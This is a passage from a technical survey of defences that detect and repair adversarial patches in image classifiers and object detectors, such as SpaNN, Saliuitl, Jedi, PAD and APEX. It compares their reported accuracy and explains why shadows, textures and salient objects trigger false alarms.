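If the numbers in the grid are vector lengths and α is 1.1, the average with the patch is 3.19 and the limit is 3.5, so the lengths in the patch fall from 10 to 3.5. The patch's share of the total length in the map falls from 44% to 24%, which makes the rest of the image more likely to determine the label. Without the patch, the average is 1.92 and the limit is 2.1, so the lengths fall from 4 to 2.1 in the foliage and from 5 to 2.1 at the shadow edge.

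Clipping therefore also affects natural features in clean images, largely as in Themis, because its limit depends on the content of the image. The damage is milder because clipping reduces a feature instead of deleting it. With α = 1.1, ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. On attacked images it rose from 0.3% to 59.6%, although the attacker had trained the patch against the network with clipping in place. In the same comparison, Hayes's defence scored 42.4% on clean images and 32.3% on attacked ones. Clipping at the same setting lowered clean accuracy more on the smaller network MobileNet-V2, from 71.6% to 65.5%.

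The method works less well when the true object produces short vectors. In one failed example, the correct label was "chocolate sauce". Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce has too little texture to produce strong features, so even the clipped patch outweighed it. Clipping was also less effective against a patch optimised for a single image, with 50.6% accuracy compared with 58.3% for a universal patch at α = 1.0.

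Clipping does not need to locate the patches, so it does not depend on how many there are. The same group developed the approach further in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In a later comparison on ImageNet, the new version recovered 84.2% of images with one patch and 78.9% of images with four.

### SpaNN

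SpaNN keeps the relative threshold but uses many values of β instead of one. Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that a single value makes a detector brittle, because it may not suit every dataset and an attacker who knows it can design a patch that looks like clean content at that value. As β varies, the number of marked positions changes differently in clean and patched images, so SpaNN examines how that number changes across all the values.

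The two illustrative grids show the difference. The table also counts clusters, by a rule explained below.

| β | Marked cells, with patch | Marked cells, without patch | Clusters, with patch | Clusters, without patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 0.9 the numbers of marked cells are almost the same, and at β = 0.6 each grid has one cluster, so either measurement alone would do little to help a detector tell the grids apart. As β increases through the three values, the number of marked cells in the patched grid drops at the second value and then stays level, while the number in the clean grid doesn't drop until the third. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found the same tendency in real images, where the number of marked positions fell at a higher β for clean images than for patched ones.

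SpaNN applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, to the summed activations of an early layer. At each threshold it groups the marked positions with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN starts a cluster from a core point, which in SpaNN is a point with at least four marked neighbours within a distance of one cell. Only the cells directly above, below, left and right are that close, so all four must be marked. The centre of a marked 3 by 3 block meets this condition and can start a cluster. A cell on a line one cell wide has at most two such neighbours, so DBSCAN discards a shadow edge this thin as noise. A shadow edge three cells wide would still form a cluster.

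SpaNN then records four features at each threshold:

- the number of marked positions
- the number of clusters
- the average distance between points in the same cluster, averaged over all clusters
- the standard deviation of that distance from one cluster to another

This gives four curves with 20 points each. SpaNN rescales every curve to run between −1 and 1, which removes the absolute counts but keeps the shape. A small convolutional network takes the four curves and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to contain a patch. SpaNN doesn't use the model's output. It also doesn't cover any part of the image, so a false positive flags a clean image but doesn't erase any content.

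Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the small network on clean images and images with one patch, using 2% of the ImageNet validation set for the ImageNet version. They tested it on images with one, two and four patches and compared it with their version of Themis, which raises an alarm as soon as covering any candidate changes the output and doesn't attempt a repair. The table gives the share of images that each detector judged correctly at its best setting. The test sets contain equal numbers of successful attacks and clean versions of the same images, so guessing would score about 50%.

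| Test set | Patches | SpaNN | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (pedestrians, object detection) | 1 | 90.2% | 87.9% |
| INRIA | 2 | 95.1% | 92.6% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects, object detection) | 1 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 2 | 91.2% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet (classification) | 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (very small images, classification) | 1 | 98.8% | 95.0% |
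| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98.8% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.8% | 69.2% |

Themis performs best in one case, a single patch on ImageNet, where its assumptions hold exactly. The image contains one square patch of known size, and covering it usually restores the right label. With four patches on ImageNet, Themis does little better than guessing, as expected of a method that tests one region at a time. It does much better with two patches on a pedestrian, possibly because Byrd Victorica and colleagues made those patches by shrinking a pattern designed to work alone. Each half-sized patch may depend on the other, so that covering either one lets the detector find the person again.

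SpaNN's lead on INRIA is less certain than it looks in the table. The patch fooled the detector on only 22.9% of the 288 test images, so the test used about 66 attacked images and 66 clean ones. A difference of 2.3 percentage points is about three images. The Pascal VOC test has more than 1,400 successful single-patch attacks, so the lead of nearly six points there is stronger evidence that SpaNN is ahead.

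The gap is much wider on attacks that failed to change the output. On ImageNet with one patch, SpaNN's accuracy was 96.4% and Themis's was 59.2%. Themis can't do well here, because covering a patch that had no effect doesn't change the output. Missing such a patch is harmless for a system that only needs correct outputs, but an operator who wants to know about attempted attacks would prefer SpaNN.

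SpaNN still worked with fewer thresholds. On ImageNet with one patch, its accuracy across both successful and failed attacks was 93.4% with four thresholds, 95.8% with ten and 96.6% with 20. Using 50 instead of 20 added only 0.3 points on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on INRIA and Pascal VOC, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting.

SpaNN's main limitation, according to its paper, is the need for retraining, since the curves differ somewhat between datasets and between models. The paper also reports results for training without any attacked images, using random curves in place of the patched examples. Accuracy with 20 thresholds and one patch stayed fairly high on ImageNet, at 93.8%. On Pascal VOC it dropped from 95.7% to 84.2%, and to 71.7% against a patch designed to look natural. Clean images alone are therefore not always enough for the detector to learn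 the limits of normal variation.

### Saliuitl

SpaNN detects attacks but can't undo them. *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) adds a repair stage. Its detection stage is almost the same as SpaNN's, with 20 thresholds, DBSCAN, the same four features and a small network that produces a score. If the score is below a chosen level, Saliuitl leaves the image untouched and returns the model's original output.

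If the score is higher, Saliuitl goes through the thresholds again, from highest to lowest. At each one, it keeps the marked positions that belong to a cluster, inpaints the matching pixels in the image, and runs the model on the result. The repaired area grows with each step because a lower threshold marks more positions. For a classifier, Saliuitl stops when the label changes and returns the new label. For an object detector, it adds any newly found objects to the output and continues. In both cases, it also stops once the marked area is large enough to hide half of the image.

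This order suits an image that contains a patch. In the patched grid, Saliuitl repairs the patch first and doesn't mark the foliage until β falls to 0.4. If the repair restores the label, the process ends before it reaches the foliage. The order is risky when the detection stage wrongly flags a clean image. In the clean grid, Saliuitl would discard the shadow edge and start repairing the foliage at β = 0.8. It would then cover more and more of the image until the label changed or half of the pixels were covered. The first change of label would probably be an error, since the original label came from an intact image. Saliuitl's results on clean images therefore depend heavily on its detection stage. In the single-patch ImageNet test, applying the defence made the output wrong on 0.71% of clean images, a measure called the lost prediction rate.

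Saliuitl doesn't need to know the size, shape or number of patches, and the comparison with Themis shows how much that matters. The table gives recovery rates on ImageNet. The last column is for Themis with a window based on half the true patch size.

| Patches | Saliuitl | Themis | Themis, size underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 17.9% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
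| 1, triangular | 50.7% | 44.2% | 41.0% |

Themis again performs best on a single square patch, but only if the defender knows the patch's size. Triangular patches cause trouble for both defenses. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the square filters in convolutional networks spread a patch's effect over square areas of the map.

On pedestrian photographs with one patch, Saliuitl recovered 59.1% of attacked images and Themis 22.7%. Han and colleagues had reported detection rates above 90% for Themis on people, but they used different patches and measured detection rather than recovery. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also had to write their own version of Themis because no official code was available, so its low recovery rate may be due as much to the harder patch and the new code as to the method. For each type of attack, they report the best result over a range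 of detection levels. A defender who has to fix the level in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

### Attacks designed to avoid detection

A patch that produced only ordinary activations would escape all of these detectors, but tests so far suggest that it would also lose much of its power. This happened in the adaptive attack on first-layer activations described earlier. Rossolini and colleagues found a similar link for Z-Mask, where patches that caused less over-activation also affected the model less.

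Byrd Victorica and colleagues gave the attacker full access to SpaNN. The attacker tried to lower SpaNN's score while still hiding people from YOLOv2. They trained five patches at each of seven levels of stealth. The stealthier patches lowered SpaNN's detection rate, but their effect on YOLOv2 fell faster. A test of the same design on Saliuitl had the same outcome.

The patches optimised against SpaNN also evaded other defences. They lowered Themis's detection rate well below what Han and colleagues had reported for an attacker with full knowledge, even though the patches were not optimised against Themis. Themis may therefore be easier to evade than its developers' test suggested. The evidence for SpaNN and Saliuitl has the same limitation so far, because it comes from the researchers who built them and covers one kind of attack on one detector.

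### Vision transformers

All the detectors described so far use the feature maps of convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a vector called a token, and repeatedly updates every token with information from the others. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token contributes. An adversarial patch in one corner can therefore influence tokens anywhere in the image from the first layers, whereas in a convolutional network its influence spreads gradually.

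Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* that transformers are also vulnerable to universal patches. They found that the tokens in the shallow layers and the network's attention can strongly affect the classification, and their defence limits the attention that tokens receive. Like clipping feature norms, this is meant to reduce a patch's influence from inside the network.

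It is an open question whether the cluster search of Themis or SpaNN would work on a transformer. Byrd Victorica and colleagues name transformers as future work for Saliuitl. They had left ViP, a defence for transformers, out of the comparison with SpaNN because it applies to a different type of model. ViP hides different parts of the image in turn, without using a saliency map, and raises an alarm if any two of the resulting predictions disagree.

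## Finding patches with edges, entropy and texture in the image

Defences that compute their map from pixel values alone work with transformers as well as convolutional networks. But pixel values don't show which regions influence the output, so a brick wall and an adversarial patch can get the same score even if the wall has no effect on the label.

### Local gradient smoothing

Naseer and colleagues noticed that patches concentrate sharp brightness changes in a small area. Their defence, local gradient smoothing, looks for areas where such changes are dense and darkens them. At each pixel (a, b) of the image x, it combines the horizontal and vertical brightness differences into one magnitude:

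‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

It then rescales the magnitudes so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If g is the rescaled map, the altered image is

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

where λ sets the strength and λg can't exceed 1. At λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and a pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

This formula would darken every sharp edge if applied to the whole image. Naseer and colleagues found that this loss of structure lowered accuracy on clean images, so they divide the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and darken only the blocks where g averages more than 0.1. This protects isolated edges. A vertical edge that appears in the map as a line one pixel wide fills 15 of a block's 225 pixels, so the block's average can't exceed 0.067, even if the edge is the sharpest in the image. A block containing a line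 two pixels wide could average 0.133 and be darkened, as could a block full of natural texture.

Naseer and colleagues tested several strengths on the ImageNet validation images with LaVAN patches near the border. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy.

| Strength | Clean images | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 55.7% |
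| λ = 1.9 | 71.8% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |

Raising λ from 1.5 to 2.3 lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 percentage points and raised it against the larger patch by 13.7 points. Even at the highest strength, accuracy on clean images fell by only 4.6 points, compared with 22.8 for Hayes's defence in the same test. Working block by block also helped. A median filter, which smooths the whole image, gave similar accuracy on clean images (70.6%) but only 63.9% against the smaller patch.

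Later attackers made patches that look like natural objects and contain less fine noise. *PAD* tests local gradient smoothing on pedestrian photographs with the detector YOLOv5s, using mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. Against a small noise-like patch, the defence raised the score from 51.1% to 91.6%. Against six natural-looking patches, the gain ranged from less than one point to 23 points. Against one printable patch, the defence lowered the score from 28.5% to 18.2%.

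### Entropy and Jedi

The entropy of a window, its unpredictability, depends on p, the share of pixels at each grey level:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over all the levels that occur. A window split evenly between two grey levels has an entropy of 1 bit. A window with all 256 levels equally common has 8 bits, the maximum for ordinary greyscale images.

The formula depends on how often each level occurs but not on where. A window with a black half and a white half has the same entropy as a chessboard, although the chessboard has many more edges. Smooth shading from black to white has high entropy even though neighbouring pixels barely differ. An entropy map can therefore mark regions that a gradient map would ignore, and vice versa.

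Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) describe adversarial patches as high-entropy regions with many edges and details, and use edge detection to find them. On a selection of patched images, they report an intersection over union (IoU) of more than 88% between the predicted mask and the true patch. IoU is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared the entropy of patches with that of 50-by-50-pixel crops from natural images. The average for patches was at least about 30% higher, but natural images varied so much that the two ranges overlapped. They also followed one patch through its training. It began as a plain colour, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise. These are observations about existing attacks, and Tarchoun and colleagues acknowledge that they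 haven't proved a patch must have high entropy.

Their defence, Jedi, uses entropy to build a mask as follows:

1. Slide a window over the image and compute the entropy at each position.
2. Keep only the positions above a threshold.
3. Remove scattered clusters.
4. Complete the outline of the remaining regions with an autoencoder, here a small neural network that turns an incomplete map into a full mask.
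5. Inpaint the mask from its edge inwards, using weighted sums of nearby pixels.

The threshold in step 2 combines statistics from clean images with an adjustment for the current image:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in a set of clean images. The weight w₁ reflects how much risk the defender accepts, and w₂ depends on the distribution of entropy in the current image. If μ is 5 bits, σ is 1 bit and the weights add up to 1.5, the threshold is 6.5 bits. A plain scene can stay below this threshold everywhere, which is impossible with a relative threshold. Tarchoun and colleagues added w₂ because no fixed threshold suited every image, especially outdoors.

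Step 3 is the main protection for natural regions that pass the threshold. According to Tarchoun and colleagues, high entropy in natural images mostly follows edges and so forms scattered clusters, while a patch forms a compact cluster. The autoencoder then fills gaps in the patch. They trained it on masks with plausible patch shapes, sizes and positions, so it could also enlarge a compact natural region that survived the clean-up.

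Jedi located patches with an IoU above 0.5 in 87.2% of cases on ImageNet, 90.7% on Pascal VOC and 93.5% on CASIA, a set of indoor images of people. Local gradient smoothing located between 34% and 57% on the same three sets. On INRIA's outdoor pedestrian photographs with natural-looking patches, however, Jedi located only 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for local gradient smoothing. INRIA's backgrounds are busier than CASIA's, which may account for part of Jedi's drop, but the patches were also different.

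On attacked ImageNet images, Jedi raised accuracy from 39.3% to 64.3%, compared with 74.1% on clean images without a defence. Tarchoun and colleagues report a "lost prediction rate" of 2.8%, the share of correct predictions that Jedi made wrong. They measured it on patched images where the attack had failed, so it doesn't measure the harm to clean images.

They also tried to build a patch that Jedi would miss. During training, they periodically checked the patch's entropy and, whenever it was too high, replaced some of its colours with similar ones already in the patch. The low-entropy patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate on Pascal VOC fell from 64% to 8%. This supports the link between entropy and attack strength, though replacing whole colours is crude, and a more refined method might weaken the patch less.

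Jedi did much worse in *PAD*'s tests on pedestrian photographs, where its masks covered at least half of the patch in only 9% to 41% of cases. *PAD* attributes Jedi's unstable results to natural regions with high entropy and to the difficulty of setting the entropy statistics for a new dataset. Jedi also doesn't check whether a masked region affected the model's output. Byrd Victorica and colleagues added this check for their comparison with SpaNN, raising an alarm only if inpainting changed the output.

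### PAD

PAD needs neither training nor reference images. It looks for two signs of a patch, content that is unrelated to its surroundings ("semantic independence") and image quality that differs from the rest of the picture ("spatial heterogeneity").

The first map uses mutual information, the amount that one window reveals about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains about window A once B is known. Suppose both windows are half black and half white. The mutual information is 1 bit if each pixel in B has the same colour as the pixel at the same position in A, and 0 if the colours are unrelated. PAD averages the mutual information between each window and its neighbours above, below, left and right. The idea is that a wall with a complicated pattern continues from one window to the next, while a patch is largely unrelated to the scene around it. This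 should make PAD less sensitive to busy backgrounds than a plain entropy map.

However, the formula in *PAD* uses the average mutual information itself as the score, so a region that shares more information with its neighbours scores higher, which is the reverse of the explanation. The map may still work because mutual information is hard to estimate from a small window. For example, if two unrelated windows each contain 100 pixels with 100 different grey levels, each pair of levels occurs once and the formula gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, even though neither window helps to predict the other. A flat window gives 0. If PAD computes the score as printed, this map may respond to busy texture much as an entropy map does.

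The second map relies on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail according to a quality setting. Recompressing a region at close to its original setting changes it very little. PAD recompresses the image at several settings Q and measures the change at each pixel:

D(x, y, Q) = (1/c) Σ [f(x, y, i) − f_Q(x, y, i)]²

Here f is the image, f_Q is its recompressed version, and the sum runs over the c colour channels. A patch pasted in from another file has usually been compressed differently, so recompression changes it more or less than its surroundings. PAD also smooths this map to reduce the influence of natural texture.

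In tests with five digitally pasted patches, the compression map alone gave better detection than the mutual information map alone for four of them. But a camera captures and compresses a printed patch together with the scene, and *PAD* reports that mutual information is more useful in that case.

PAD scales both maps to the same range, averages them and keeps the top 20% of values in each image. The threshold is relative because the values vary greatly with image content, but this means a fifth of the map passes even when there is no patch. Two later steps protect clean regions. The first erodes small dots and narrow bridges between regions. The second uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines the regions of an image. PAD masks a SAM region only if the kept pixels cover more than half of it, which scattered pixels rarely do. It then paints the whole region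 black, so it can remove an entire shop window when the kept pixels cover only part of it.

PAD's masks covered at least half of the patch for 65% to 86% of printable patches and for 31% to 81% of natural-looking ones, depending on the attack. On clean pedestrian photographs, PAD changed the mean average precision of three detectors by less than half a point. But detection scores do not always reflect damage to the background, and Jing and colleagues later found noticeable false positives in PAD's masks on most of the attacked images they tested.

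### APEX

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, a defence that keeps much of PAD's design but crops the image around possible objects and searches each crop separately, rather than searching the whole image at once.

APEX takes its crops from the object detector. A detector usually discards boxes with a confidence score below about 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that a patch can push a person's score below this level but rarely close to zero. APEX therefore keeps every box that scores at least 0.1 for the type of object it protects, and merges overlapping boxes.

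Cropping matters because APEX, like PAD, marks a fixed share of the map, in this case the top 15%. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, APEX would mark 150,000 pixels. A patch of 50 by 50 has only 2,500, so more than 98% of the marked pixels would be outside it. If trees covered a fifth of the image and scored higher than the patch, APEX would mark none of the patch. In a crop of 200 by 200 pixels that contains the patch but no trees, APEX would mark 6,000 pixels, and up to 42% of them could be in the patch.

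The same rule marks 15% of a crop around a person who has no patch, so any errors tend to fall on the objects the detector needs to find. The search can also miss a patch outside the crops. At a threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 found 96.8% of the people in INRIA but only 80.9% of those in COCO. A patch that works from anywhere in the image, like the one by Liu and colleagues described earlier, wouldn't need to be near a person.

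Within each crop, APEX computes two maps. The first, a blur heat map, comes from a blurred copy. Blurring weakens fine natural texture, while a patch's blocks of colour and strong contrasts tend to survive. APEX computes the mutual information E between neighbouring windows of the blurred copy, then increases it according to the local entropy Ĥ, which it measures in the original and scales from 0 to 1:

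heat = E × (1 + 0.5 Ĥ)

This factor can raise a score by up to 50% in the busiest areas. Wang and colleagues added it because flat areas have low mutual information even without a patch. As in PAD, the formula gives high scores to areas with high mutual information, although they expect a patch to lower mutual information.

The second map, a boundary heat map, marks places where the direction or strength of edges changes abruptly. APEX computes it at three image sizes and averages the results. The map is meant to catch patches that match the background's colours but have a sharp or irregular outline.

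APEX averages the two maps, marks the top 15% and removes small isolated regions. It then masks each SAM region that is more than 70% covered, compared with 50% for PAD. Finally, it enlarges the mask slightly and fills it with LaMa, an inpainting network. The whole process takes several seconds per image. APEX needs no training, but Wang and colleagues chose its settings by comparing 625 combinations on recall and false positives, which requires images with known patches.

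The tests covered eight attacks that hide people from detectors, including two designed for infrared cameras. In the recall figures, a patch counts as found only if the IoU between the mask and the patch is above 0.5.

| Kind of patch | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns (3 attacks) | 38–48% | 60–69% | 75–82% |
| Natural-looking (3 attacks) | 5–8% | 40–48% | 62–71% |
| Infrared (2 attacks) | 19–27% | 45–51% | 66–71% |

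APEX performed best against every attack, though it missed about a third of the natural-looking patches. Wang and colleagues report that it also did clearly better than other methods on patches smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, flower-shaped patches and patches that blend into a busy background.

They counted an image as a false positive when the wrongly marked area exceeded a fixed share of the image. They tried limits of 1%, 3% and 5%, and APEX's false-positive rate was much higher at 1% than at 3% or 5%. Even the 1% limit is lenient, because it allows 10,000 wrongly marked pixels in a one-megapixel image, four times the area of the patch in the example above. The following table shows what happened when they removed parts of APEX, though they don't specify which limit they used.

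| Version | Abstract: recall | Abstract: false positives | Natural-looking: recall | Natural-looking: false positives | Infrared: recall | Infrared: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APEX | 82.4% | 5.6% | 67.8% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 19.5% |
| Without cropping | 75.7% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 15.4% | 62.6% | 18.3% |
| Without blur map | 61.9% | 1.3% | 53.6% | 6.0% | 60.1% | 12.6% |
| Without boundary map | 93.7% | 24.0% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 68.2% | 35.9% |

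Cropping raised recall by four to seven points. It lowered false positives for the two kinds of colour patch but not for infrared ones. The boundary map reduced false positives much more than cropping did. Without it, APEX found more patches but made false positives in about a quarter to a third of images. These figures all come from attacked images, so they don't measure how often APEX masks part of a clean image.

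In a test with a printed patch 28 centimetres wide, seen from three metres, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 11.2% with PAD, 2.1% with Jedi and 1.9% with APEX. Wang and colleagues attribute PAD's poor result to masks that covered parts of the person's body, so its false positives helped the attacker. APEX's margin over Jedi is small, and the attack was weak even without a defence. With APEX, the success rate also varied with clothing, from 4.0% on people in black clothes to 6.3% in striped clothes and 7.0% in checked ones.

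Wang and colleagues also trained patches to evade APEX by reducing the number of boxes the detector proposes, resembling their surroundings, or both. Detection with APEX was only slightly worse against these patches than against the ordinary patch. However, they imitated the surroundings by matching only the average and spread of the colours, not the mutual information that APEX measures, and they added no loss term aimed at the boundary map. An attack aimed directly at both maps might work better.

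APEX made far more errors on abstract paintings. Wang and colleagues added patches to paintings of people and measured a recall of 78.4% with a false-positive rate of 27.5%. Cubist works were especially difficult, and APEX wrongly marked areas on the faces as patches. The brushwork resembles a patch's texture. Detectors trained on photographs also often fail to recognise painted people, which makes the crops unreliable. APEX also failed in extremely low light, on infrared images that it had blurred too heavily, and on a patch shaped like a person, which caused incorrect segmentation.

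## Why shadows, textures and salient objects cause false alarms

A clean region can score high because it contains a sharp change in brightness, has dense texture, or is the object the model is supposed to recognise. These causes often occur together. A road sign has a hard outline and dense lettering, and may also be the main object in the picture. Each cause affects gradient, activation and entropy maps differently, so a defence that avoids false alarms from one cause may still produce them from another.

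### Sharp changes in brightness

The first layer of a convolutional network usually contains filters that respond to edges. A simple example is [−1, 0, 1], which subtracts the brightness of the pixel on the left from that of the pixel on the right. Suppose a shadow falls across a pavement, and the brightness along one row of pixels is

50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150

The filter gives 150 − 50 = 100 at the third and fourth pixels. It gives 0 at the second and fifth, where both neighbours are equally bright. It also gives 0 everywhere on an even surface, whether in shadow or in sunlight.

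The response depends only on the size of the brightness step, so a painted line or the border of an adversarial patch with the same step would also give 100. Later layers combine many such responses and can learn that a shadow is not an object, but a defence that uses only the first layer doesn't have that information.

Soft shadows are less likely to cause false alarms. If the brightness rises from 50 to 150 in steps of 10, the response along the slope is only 20. Hard edges, such as the edge of a nearby post's shadow in direct sunlight, are therefore the most likely to pass a threshold.

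A thin shadow edge may pass the grouping step, which often discards thin shapes, because the network's response can be wider than the edge. ResNet-50's first-layer filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so three neighbouring positions in each row of the feature map overlap a vertical edge. A strip three positions wide is enough to start a cluster in SpaNN. The three positions won't respond equally, so the strip should get thinner as β rises. This is an inference from the network's design, and the effect may be small in practice.

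Glare should behave similarly. A reflection that overexposes the camera is uniformly white inside, so an edge filter responds only around its rim. If the highlight is small, the rim fills it entirely and the response is a compact blob. Sunlight on a wet road produces many of these blobs close together.

There is little direct evidence on shadows. Wang and colleagues tested APEX against a printed patch in four places with different lighting and measured how often the attack succeeded, but they did not measure how often APEX masked something harmless. The attack succeeded 1.9% of the time in a hallway (200 lux), 2.0% in a laboratory (500 lux), 4.0% on a balcony (1,000 lux) and 3.2% outdoors (10,000 lux). Shadows might have contributed to the higher rates in the two brighter places, but the backgrounds also differed, and bright light changes the patch's appearance.

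### Dense texture

A single shadow edge leaves most of its surroundings unmarked, but the shadow of a fence may not. Suppose its stripes are two pixels wide:

50, 50, 150, 150, 50, 50, 150, 150

The filter now gives 100 or −100 at every position that has two neighbours. The edges are so close together that they fill the area, and cluster-based defences are meant to detect this pattern. Foliage, gravel, print and patterned cloth can also produce dense edges, though less regularly.

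The scale of the texture also matters. If the stripes were one pixel wide, the left and right neighbours would always be equal and this filter would give 0. A real network has several kinds of filter, so most textures will activate some of them, but the same hedge may score differently at five metres than at fifty.

Stripes and gravel could both produce high values across an activation map, but an entropy map would distinguish them. Two-tone stripes have an entropy of 1 bit, while gravel with 64 equally common grey levels has 6 bits.

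A shadow edge can still raise the entropy of a surface that is already textured. Let q be the share of a window that lies in shadow, and suppose that the dark and bright parts have no grey level in common. The entropy of the window is then

H = h(q) + q · H(shadow) + (1 − q) · H(lit)

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is never more than 1 bit. On a plain wall, both parts have an entropy of 0, so the edge gives 1 bit at most. Now suppose that the gravel's levels run from 128 to 191 in the sun, and that a shadow halves them to between 64 and 95. The shaded part has 32 levels and 5 bits. A window split evenly between the two has 1 + 2.5 + 3 = 6.5 bits, half a bit more than the gravel in full sun. That could be enough to cross a threshold.

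Published examples show that busy scenes cause errors. In Wang and colleagues' images, Jedi marked many clean areas, and *PAD* wrongly marked areas at the bottom of the frame. A competitor selected these images, so they don't show how common the errors are. *Segment and Complete* (2021) compares three filters that remove fine detail from the whole image or parts of it, and reports that local gradient smoothing damaged image quality the most, which lowered performance on clean images.

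Coarse patterns may cause more false alarms than fine ones. APEX struggled with cubist paintings but located patches accurately in a divisionist painting, which is made of small, separate dabs of colour. Its blurring step could explain the difference, since blurring merges small dabs but leaves large, hard-edged shapes visible. This comparison rests on only a few examples.

The clearest report of false alarms from complicated backgrounds comes from a defence that doesn't use a saliency map. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, add small patterns of their own to the image. One kind, a canary, is a picture of something like a zebra, trained so that an object detector finds it in clean images but misses it near an adversarial patch. The defence works as follows:

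1. Run the detector and look for weak boxes, where it finds some sign of a person but not enough to report one. If there are none, treat the image as clean.
2. Place a canary in or beside each weak box.
3. Run the detector again, and raise an alarm if it misses any canary.

The canary wrongly flagged 4.9% of 6,071 clean images, and local gradient smoothing flagged 5.8% in the same comparison. Feng and colleagues explain that a complex background can hide the canary from the detector, and they show a clean image where this happened.

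The canary's false-alarm rate is low partly because most clean images never reach the second step. Only 15.5% of the images had a weak box around an object that was not under attack. About a third of the images in which the defence placed a canary therefore produced false alarms. This is only indirect evidence about saliency maps, which may fail on different backgrounds from a canary.

Training on images from the location being monitored can reduce false alarms. When Feng and colleagues trained the patterns on 20 images from each location in their own photographs, every alarm was correct. The operator of a fixed surveillance camera could do the same because the background stays the same throughout the day. The photographs covered 14 indoor and outdoor situations, but the detection scores combine different lighting conditions, so they don't isolate the effect of shadows.

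A trained detector may also learn to tell a patch from natural texture. PatchZero, a defence by Xu and colleagues, trains a network to find a patch's pixels instead of applying a threshold to a texture measure. They report little loss of performance on clean images, but the network may miss patches unlike the ones it was trained on.

### The main object

In a clean image, the class score should depend mainly on the object, so high gradient values on a dog in a photograph labelled "dog" mean that the classifier is working properly. The defence produces a false positive because it flags strong influence as a sign of attack.

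The usual argument for these maps is that influence is spread more widely in a clean image than in a patched one. Sharma and colleagues say that an unattacked model's output depends on the entire image, whereas a patch produces a dense cluster in the map. This is more plausible for a street scene or a beach than for a bird against a plain sky, where nearly all the evidence for the label lies in a small area. Sharma and colleagues accept that the intended object can be highly active in the map, and they name the quality of the map as the main limit on these defences.

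A salient object can also score higher than a real patch on the saliency map. *Jujutsu* shows an attacked image in which the unfiltered map peaks on a natural feature instead of the patch. Covering that point would remove valid content and leave the attack in place. *Jujutsu*'s average filter corrected the error in this example.

Sharma and colleagues also say that patches generally don't overlap with salient objects, which would make the two easier to separate. But an attacker can choose where to put the patch. Patches that hide people are often printed on clothing, and the survey describes a digital attack by Lang and colleagues that uses a heat map to place the patch where the image's features are densest. In such cases, the saliency map may merge the patch and the object into one region, and a mask that covers the patch will also cover part of the object.

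### How each kind of map responds

The table compares the three causes. Entries with researchers' names refer to published findings or arguments, and the rest are inferences from how the maps work.

| Cause | Gradient map | Activation map | Entropy map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow edge | Usually low, because the label rarely depends on it. A shadow that helps to identify an object, such as the one under a car, could score high. | High in early layers, because edge filters respond to any contrast. The thin shape often fails the grouping step. | Low on a plain surface, because two tones give at most 1 bit. Higher on a surface that is already textured. |
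| Dense texture | Low in an irrelevant background. High where the texture identifies the class, as fur does. | High in early layers, and dense enough to form a cluster. | High if there are many grey levels, as Tarchoun and colleagues found in natural images. Low for two-tone print or stripes. |
| Main object | High, because it supports the label. Naseer and colleagues blame this for the damage that Hayes's defence did to clean images. | Depends on contrast in early layers. Han and colleagues argue that natural features also matter in deep layers. | Depends on the surface. A plain white mug scores low and a patterned shirt scores high. |

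Combining two maps can remove some false positives. A brick wall behind a dog might score high for entropy and low on a gradient map, while a smooth-coated dog might do the reverse. A rule that requires both scores to be high would flag neither region. It would still flag a dog with a shaggy, many-coloured coat, and it would miss any patch that scored low on either map.

### Why covering a candidate does not clear the main object

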